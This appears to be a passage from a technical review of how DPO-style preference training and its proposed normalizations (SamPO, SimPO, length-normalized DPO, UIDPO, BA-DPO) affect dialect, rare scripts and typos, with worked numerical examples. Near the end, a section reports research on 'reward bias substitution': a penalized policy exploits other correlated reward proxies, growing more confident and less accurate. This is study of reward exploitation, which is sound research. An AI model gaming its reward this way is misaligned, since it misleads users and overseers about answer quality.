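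The training data may be one cause. Nayeem and Rafiei found that 81% of the regional forms in public preference, reward and safety datasets were American. DPO learns from differences between preferred and rejected answers, so this imbalance would not directly train a model to favor American spellings if they were equally common in both.

Ten chat models also favored American English when generating text. When they were asked to answer in English, an automatic method classified 66% to 79% of their responses as American. When they were asked for British English, it still classified 30% to 70% as American.

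### Typos and look-alike letters

Tests with typos show that explicit reward models can be sensitive to misspellings unrelated to dialect. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways. One test replaced a letter in 30% of words with a neighboring one on the keyboard. Seven explicit models lost an average of 5 percentage points of accuracy, but the results ranged from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 6.

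Replacing letters with look-alikes lowered accuracy far more. The Cyrillic "е" looks the same as the Latin "e", but a computer stores it as a different character, so the tokenizer splits the word differently. Six of the explicit models fell to between 51% and 63% accuracy, not much better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat, this cut the average drop in accuracy across all the alterations from 15.3 points to 7.9, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. Its accuracy on the original text fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

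Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) included two DPO models among the 26 reward models they tested in *Reward Auditor*. They measured whether changing the text made a model less confident in the better answer, where confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the reward margin between the two answers. Typos in the prompt significantly reduced the confidence of 11 of the 21 explicit reward models but of neither DPO model.

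Of the two DPO models, Tülu 2 13B showed no significant drop in confidence when synonyms replaced words in the answers or when the answers were in another language. SOLAR 10.7B's confidence fell in both cases, and fell further when the answers became longer or had more formatting. Synonyms also reduced the confidence of 17 of the 21 explicit reward models. A model that starts with low confidence has less room for a drop, and two DPO models are too few to show that implicit or explicit rewards are more robust.

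Zang and colleagues put typos only in the prompts, so their test can't show whether an implicit reward penalizes a misspelled answer. No published study appears to have measured DPO's implicit rewards on answers that differ only in spelling.

Typos are also an imperfect substitute for dialect. In Yang's reasoning tests, switching to African American English lowered language models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character changes and translations lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points.

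### Most of the gap between Englishes appears before DPO

A chatbot may serve speakers of some dialects worse for reasons that have little to do with its reward. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after each stage of training. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one person describes the word and another tries to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

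The base models had low accuracy in all three varieties of English, about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy in every variety, but not equally. One fine-tuned version of Mistral improved by 29.3 percentage points in American English, 20.3 in Nigerian English and 15.2 in Indian English. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point before fine-tuning and preference training to as much as 17.1 points afterward.

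Preference training had a much smaller effect than fine-tuning. Applying DPO to that fine-tuned Mistral produced Zephyr, which was significantly better in American English, so DPO may have widened the gap somewhat. Starling, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, showed no significant change in any variety. Most of the gap therefore came from fine-tuning, but someone who compared only the base model with the finished chatbot would attribute it to preference training.

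Ryan and colleagues also found that a biased reward model doesn't necessarily produce a biased language model. Starling's reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on a set of opinionated questions, but the language model trained with it didn't seem to pick up that bias.

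## Which normalizations have been proposed, and what does each correct?

Most of the proposed normalizations correct for the number of tokens in an answer, and a newer method corrects for raters' biases. None of them stops DPO from attaching reward to particular spellings. Some could create a new disadvantage, because a penalty on tokens lowers the reward of any text that the tokenizer splits into many tokens, and removing the reference model makes the score depend on perplexity again. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on English chat benchmarks, so there is almost no direct evidence about dialects or rare languages.

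### The choice of unit changes the ranking

Suppose a model scores three 400-character versions of the same answer, one in standard spelling, one in dialect, and one in a rare script that needs three bytes per character. The table shows invented but plausible log-probabilities in nats, both as totals and divided by different measures of length.

| Version | Tokens | Bytes | Total | Per token | Per character | Per byte | Log-ratio before training |
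|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 400 | −120 | −1.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Dialect | 110 | 400 | −150 | −1.36 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Rare script | 250 | 1,200 | −200 | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.17 | 0 |

The total and the per-character average rank the standard version first and the rare script last. The per-token and per-byte averages rank the rare script first, because they divide its log-probability by a much larger number. This can happen when a tokenizer splits characters into bytes, because the first byte of a character often makes the next one easy to predict, and the many nearly certain tokens raise the average.

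The dialect version is less likely than the standard one and about equally long, so it scores lower whichever unit of length the normalization uses. Changing the unit therefore can't remove a penalty on unlikely spellings.

Per-character averages don't depend on the tokenizer, but characters aren't comparable between scripts. A Chinese version of the same content might need only 120 characters. With a total of −200, its per-character average would be −1.67, far below the others.

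Before training, only the log-ratio is equal for all three versions. It is zero, so dividing it by the number of tokens or any other unit of length changes nothing. The unit matters once training changes the probabilities. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the total log-ratios are −5, −5.5 and −12.5, and averaging per token makes them equal again. But if training lowers each version's total log-probability by 5, the total log-ratios are equal, and averaging per token makes them unequal (−0.05, −0.045 and −0.02). Whether averaging is fairer depends on which case is closer to DPO's effect on finely split text, which nobody seems to have measured.

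### Charging for each token

Park and colleagues, whose evidence on length appeared earlier, proposed a direct penalty. They subtract α for each token from the reward in the original objective and then derive the loss in the same way as for DPO. The best policy becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − α|y|)/β )

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss is

−log σ( DPO margin + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻| ).

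A pair gets less weight when the preferred answer is longer, because the added terms account for part of the raters' choice, and more weight when it is shorter.

At a given β, the penalty brought answers close to the length of the fine-tuned starting model's, with no significant change in win rate. But when Park and colleagues compared models whose answers were about equally long, the penalized models' win rates were almost 20% higher than plain DPO's on conversations and almost 15% higher on summaries. Plain DPO needed a high β to keep its answers short, whereas the penalized models could use a lower β and learn more from the preferences. Some length bias remained, since the penalized models' implicit reward still rose with length on answers that the policy wrote itself.

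This remedy could do more harm than good for text that needs many tokens. Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 for the conversations. Suppose β is 0.1 and all three versions in the table deserve the same reward. At the optimum, the dialect version's implicit reward is 0.1 below the standard version's, and the rare-script version's is 1.5 below it. The odds of the dialect version against the standard one are then 2.7 times lower than under the reference model, and the odds of the rare-script version are about 3.3 million times lower. Plain DPO has no such gaps at its optimum, so the penalty would lower the scores of text just because the tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

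Developers could limit the harm by measuring length in characters or words instead of tokens, although neither unit is comparable across all languages. Anyone using the trained model to score responses could also add α|y| back to each implicit reward, which recovers the original reward up to a constant for the prompt. Yang and colleagues' cross-lingual reward, described earlier, sets α separately for each language.

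### Counting the same number of tokens

SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed, takes the token count of the shorter answer, T_min, and picks that many tokens at random from the longer one. It then adds up the log-ratios of the tokens it has kept. On average, this gives

margin = β × T_min × (m⁺ − m⁻)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean log-ratios per token. The part of DPO's margin that came from the difference in length has gone.

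This would fix the earlier example, in which a correct dialect answer lost because it had 150 tokens and the wrong answer had only 100. With 100 tokens from each, the correct answer has an expected reward of −0.4 and the wrong answer −0.5, so the correct answer ranks higher.

SamPO doesn't help when both answers are in a language that needs many tokens. If each answer takes 2.5 times as many tokens as in English, T_min is also 2.5 times as large. Assuming the same mean log-ratios, the margin grows by the same factor, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 2.5.

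Lu and colleagues also tried a version without random sampling, which multiplies m⁺ − m⁻ by the average length of the two answers. Tulu 2 13B's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% with SamPO, 14.5% with this averaging version and 15.0% with plain DPO. Lu and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths away useful variation between tokens. In a larger test on a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators judged 78.2% of answers acceptable after SamPO and 72.0% after DPO.

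As the MultiPref experiments showed, however, SamPO doesn't reliably shorten answers.

### Averaging without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, change the reward more radically. They drop the reference model and use the policy's average log-probability per token:

reward = (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

The loss also includes a target margin γ, the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's:

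−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ).

SimPO was designed mainly to bring the training reward closer to what guides the model when it writes. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half still had a lower average log-probability for the preferred answer. SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average log-probability as the reward. It also cut training time by about 20%, because it doesn't run a reference model.

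In the four main comparisons, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. Without the averaging, the score of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the score to 16.8%.

Meng and colleagues also measured how strongly the average log-probability of held-out answers correlated with their length. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO's lower correlation than SimPO without averaging agrees with the earlier evidence that the reference model limits length bias.

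Other results are less favorable to SimPO. When Lu and colleagues used it to train Tulu 2 13B, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 10.0% to 7.8%. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, a small model trained with SimPO averaged only 15 tokens per answer. In one case, the preferred answer offered to provide some links, and the model wrote only "Sure!" SimPO is sensitive to its settings, and Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same across methods, so better tuning might have prevented this.

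For dialect, removing the reference model matters more than averaging. With β = 2, a typical value for SimPO, the dialect version in the table starts with a reward 0.33 below the standard version's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap corresponds to a 58% preference for the standard version before any preference training. The rare script starts with a reward 0.8 above the standard version's, an equally arbitrary advantage.

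A rearrangement of DPO's margin shows exactly which correction SimPO gives up:

DPO margin = β log π(y⁺|x) − β log π(y⁻|x) − γ_ref

γ_ref = β log π_ref(y⁺|x) − β log π_ref(y⁻|x)

Meng and colleagues point out that DPO's reference model sets a different target margin, γ_ref, for each pair. If the reference model makes "tonight" nine times as likely as "tonite", γ_ref at β = 0.1 is 0.22 when raters preferred "tonight" and −0.22 when they preferred "tonite". SimPO uses the same margin, γ, in both cases, so it does not offset the rare spelling's low likelihood.

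*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) instead treats γ as a hypothetical reference model that puts the preferred answer ahead by the same amount in every pair. No such model can exist if some raters prefer "tonight" and others prefer "tonite", because it would have to put each spelling ahead of the other.

Like other reference-free training, SimPO could still make dialect more common if the data includes direct comparisons between dialect and standard writing. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair containing the standard and dialect versions from the table would start training with a weight of 0.79 if raters preferred the dialect version and 0.66 if they preferred the standard one. With DPO, the weight would start at 0.5 in both cases.

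### Averaging the log-ratio

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratio over the answer's tokens:

reward = (β/|y|) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

In all three versions in the table, the margin starts at zero, as in plain DPO. With length-normalized DPO, the margin doesn't change if both answers in a pair need 2.5 times as many tokens and the mean log-ratios stay the same. This removes the inflation of β that SamPO leaves in place.

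Zhao and colleagues found that it produced shorter answers than plain DPO at every value of β they tried. Limite 1B, the small model mentioned at the start, is a recent example of its use.

Meng and colleagues tested it on two versions of Mistral 7B and found that it helped one and hurt the other. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Fine-tuned base model | Instruction-tuned model |
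|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

The base model's preference data had a strong length bias, whereas the preferred and rejected answers for the instruction-tuned model were about equally long. Meng and colleagues conclude that length normalization helps DPO mainly when the data has a length bias. This is plausible but not firmly established, because the comparison involves two models that also differed in their starting point and the source of their answers.

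In the base model, length-normalized DPO did almost as well as SimPO. So most of SimPO's advantage there may have come from length normalization, which developers can use without giving up the reference model. A target margin didn't help DPO in either model, and Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO got steadily worse as they increased the margin.

The averaging has a less obvious cost. Plain DPO's optimum keeps the reference model's odds between equally good answers. If the normalized reward matches the true reward up to a constant c(x) for the prompt, then

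log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = |y| × (r(x,y) + c(x))/β

so the total change in an answer's log-probability grows with its number of tokens. Suppose the three versions are equally good and their mean log-ratio is −0.02. Their normalized rewards are equal, but their total log-ratios are −2, −2.2 and −5. The odds of the policy writing the rare script instead of the standard version have fallen by a factor of e³, or about 20. With a positive mean, they would have risen. Equal scores can therefore hide a growing generation bias.

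### Even probabilities and uncertain prompts

Two methods from autumn 2026 adjust for something other than length. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, start from a theory in psycholinguistics that people prefer language in which information is spread evenly. Their method, UIDPO, rewards answers whose log-probabilities don't jump from one token to the next:

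reward = β × [ αG − (1 − α)L ]

G is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities over the whole answer. L measures local jumps by averaging the absolute differences in log-probability between each token and its two neighbors. The best value of α was 0.25, which puts most of the weight on avoiding jumps.

Used as a score, this reward would penalize a single "tonite" in an otherwise standard sentence but not a dialect passage in which every word is equally surprising. If five tokens have log-probabilities of −1, −1, −5, −1 and −1, the term in brackets is about −3.6. If all five are at −5, it is essentially zero, the same as if all five were at −1.

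On chat benchmarks, UIDPO did about as well as SimPO. With Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2 against SimPO's 51.9%, and Li and Xu think the difference is probably noise. One variant that used only G and rewarded low variation made Mistral's answers almost five times as long, probably because long nonsense has very even probabilities.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, address labels that are noisier for some prompts than for others. They use datasets in which raters also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer. If s is that strength, τ a constant and q(x) an estimate of the uncertainty for the prompt, they put one of two expressions into the loss in place of DPO's margin:

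margin/q(x) − τs

(margin − τs)/q(x)

For a more uncertain prompt, the first expression requires a larger margin to meet the target, while the second keeps the target the same but makes missing it matter less. A small network estimates q(x) from features of the prompt, within limits of 0.5 and 2. To train the network, the researchers first train five extra policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each policy's margins on the prompts it hasn't seen.

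Their best version combines the second expression with length normalization. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as the judge. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. These gains come from several changes at once.

Prompts in a rare language could get a larger q(x) if preferences about them are noisier, or just because their answers have more tokens. Khorasani and colleagues prove that q(x) can differ between prompts because their answer lengths vary by different amounts, and that length normalization removes this effect in a simple case. But both answers to a prompt share the same q(x), so q(x) can't correct a score bias between two spellings. HelpSteer3 includes a multilingual part, but the headline results don't separate languages and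 include no test of dialect.

### Correcting for the raters

If raters mark down dialect, no adjustment for length will undo it. *BA-DPO*, whose length experiments appeared earlier, adds a term for each rater's bias to DPO's margin:

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( DPO margin + θ_k [δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻)] )

Here δ is 1 if an answer has an attribute the developer has declared, and 0 otherwise. The number θ_k is rater k's bias toward that attribute, and training estimates it together with the policy. A pair gets less weight when the rater's choice agrees with their bias and more when it goes against it.

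Suppose the attribute is standard spelling, and 60% of raters choose "tonight" over "tonite" purely because it looks more familiar. At β = 0.1, plain DPO's ideal policy would raise the odds in favor of "tonight" from 9:1 to 519:1. A shared bias term of θ = log(60/40), or about 0.41, accounts for the whole preference, so the odds stay at 9:1.

However, the votes would be the same if "tonight" really were the better answer. The paper proves that the labels determine how raters' biases differ from one another, but not their average. Moving an amount c from every rater's bias into the reward leaves the predicted votes unchanged but multiplies the policy's odds in favor of the attribute by e^(c/β). Someone therefore has to decide how common the attribute should be. By default, the policy keeps the reference model's rate, but a developer can choose a different one. Making the two spellings equally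 common would take an offset of 0.22, the same as the earlier reward gap.

In the main experiment, 60 simulated raters with known biases judged answers that ended with a first name signaling gender and race. DPO raised the probability of the favored kind of name from about 0.5 to 0.96, and the bias terms removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With real raters, the bias terms removed about half of the extra length that DPO caused. The paper mentions that raters may be biased about language variety, but its experiments cover only names, length and Markdown formatting.

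Using the method for dialect would require a reliable way to detect dialect in each answer. It would also require pairs in which only one answer is in dialect, because otherwise the bias term is zero and the method is the same as plain DPO. Related attributes could interfere. When the researchers declared only one of the two signals in the names, the method removed only part of that signal's bias, and the other signal's bias remained. Dialect writing may be more informal or shorter, so a single term for dialect could have the same problem.

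*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which addresses disagreement among raters by choosing the policy that comes as close as possible to what the worst-off group of raters wants. That could help dialect speakers who are a minority among the raters, but not if they themselves give dialect lower ratings.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

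A correction can also push the policy toward a different bias, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. This can occur when a reward depends on several proxies for quality that are correlated with each other. If a correction suppresses one proxy, the policy can still exploit the others.

They demonstrated it with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using an explicit reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model expressed more confidence in its answers (0.84 instead of 0.80 on average), and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Both figures stayed about the same when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. A plausible reason for the higher confidence is that the model shortened its answers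 partly by leaving out hedges.

Standard tests can miss the problem because they score a fixed set of answers, while the policy writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on the fixed answers alone can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even when the true reward is known. In their proof, the reward model and test answers stay the same, but the correction succeeds with one reference model and does harm with another. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution.

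The proof applies to training with a KL penalty, and the paper extends its framework to methods like DPO. The proof works by changing the reference model, so it doesn't carry over directly to SimPO, which has no reference model in its loss. SimPO isn't necessarily safe, because its reward can still depend on correlated features. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that it could in principle be exploited, since nothing explicitly keeps the policy near its starting point.

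Spelling could be one of these correlated features. A policy penalized for every token can use fewer tokens by leaving out content, but also by replacing a two-token spelling with a one-token spelling. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy after a correction. Someone concerned about dialect would need to track that too.

### Matching remedies to causes

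| Cause | What addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One answer has more tokens than the other | SamPO, length-normalized DPO, SimPO | Raters may still prefer longer answers |
| Both answers need extra tokens | Length-normalized DPO, SimPO | Margins become too small if the extra tokens hadn't increased them |
| The reference model finds the text unlikely | Dividing by its probability, as plain DPO does | The policy keeps the reference model's odds |
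| Training attaches reward to particular tokens | None of these methods | The full effect |
| Raters prefer familiar writing | BA-DPO's bias terms | Someone must decide how much of the preference is bias |

The earlier four-word example, in which the unseen spelling "tonite" ended up with a lower reward than "tonight", illustrates the gap in the fourth row. Every answer was one token long, so averaging over tokens changes nothing, SamPO has no tokens to remove, and a length penalty cancels. Both training answers used standard spelling, so a term for spelling bias is zero. A target margin or an uncertainty estimate changes the size of the update, but not which words it raises or lowers. SimPO's update also has the same direction, and its score puts "tonite" at a further disadvantage by including the word's low initial probability.

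Addressing this cause requires changing the training data or how the model generalizes, for example by training on answers in several spellings or encouraging similar scores for paraphrases. Normalization also can't make up for the underlying model's lack of knowledge of a language. Scoring answers under an English prompt helped in the multilingual tests, but it addresses a separate problem with the language of the prompt.

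No reported results for these methods measure their effect on dialect writing. The closest test in less-resourced languages is Yang and colleagues' work on Bengali, Swahili and Thai, which included a length penalty in the implicit reward. But they didn't separate the penalty's effect from the effect of the English prompts.
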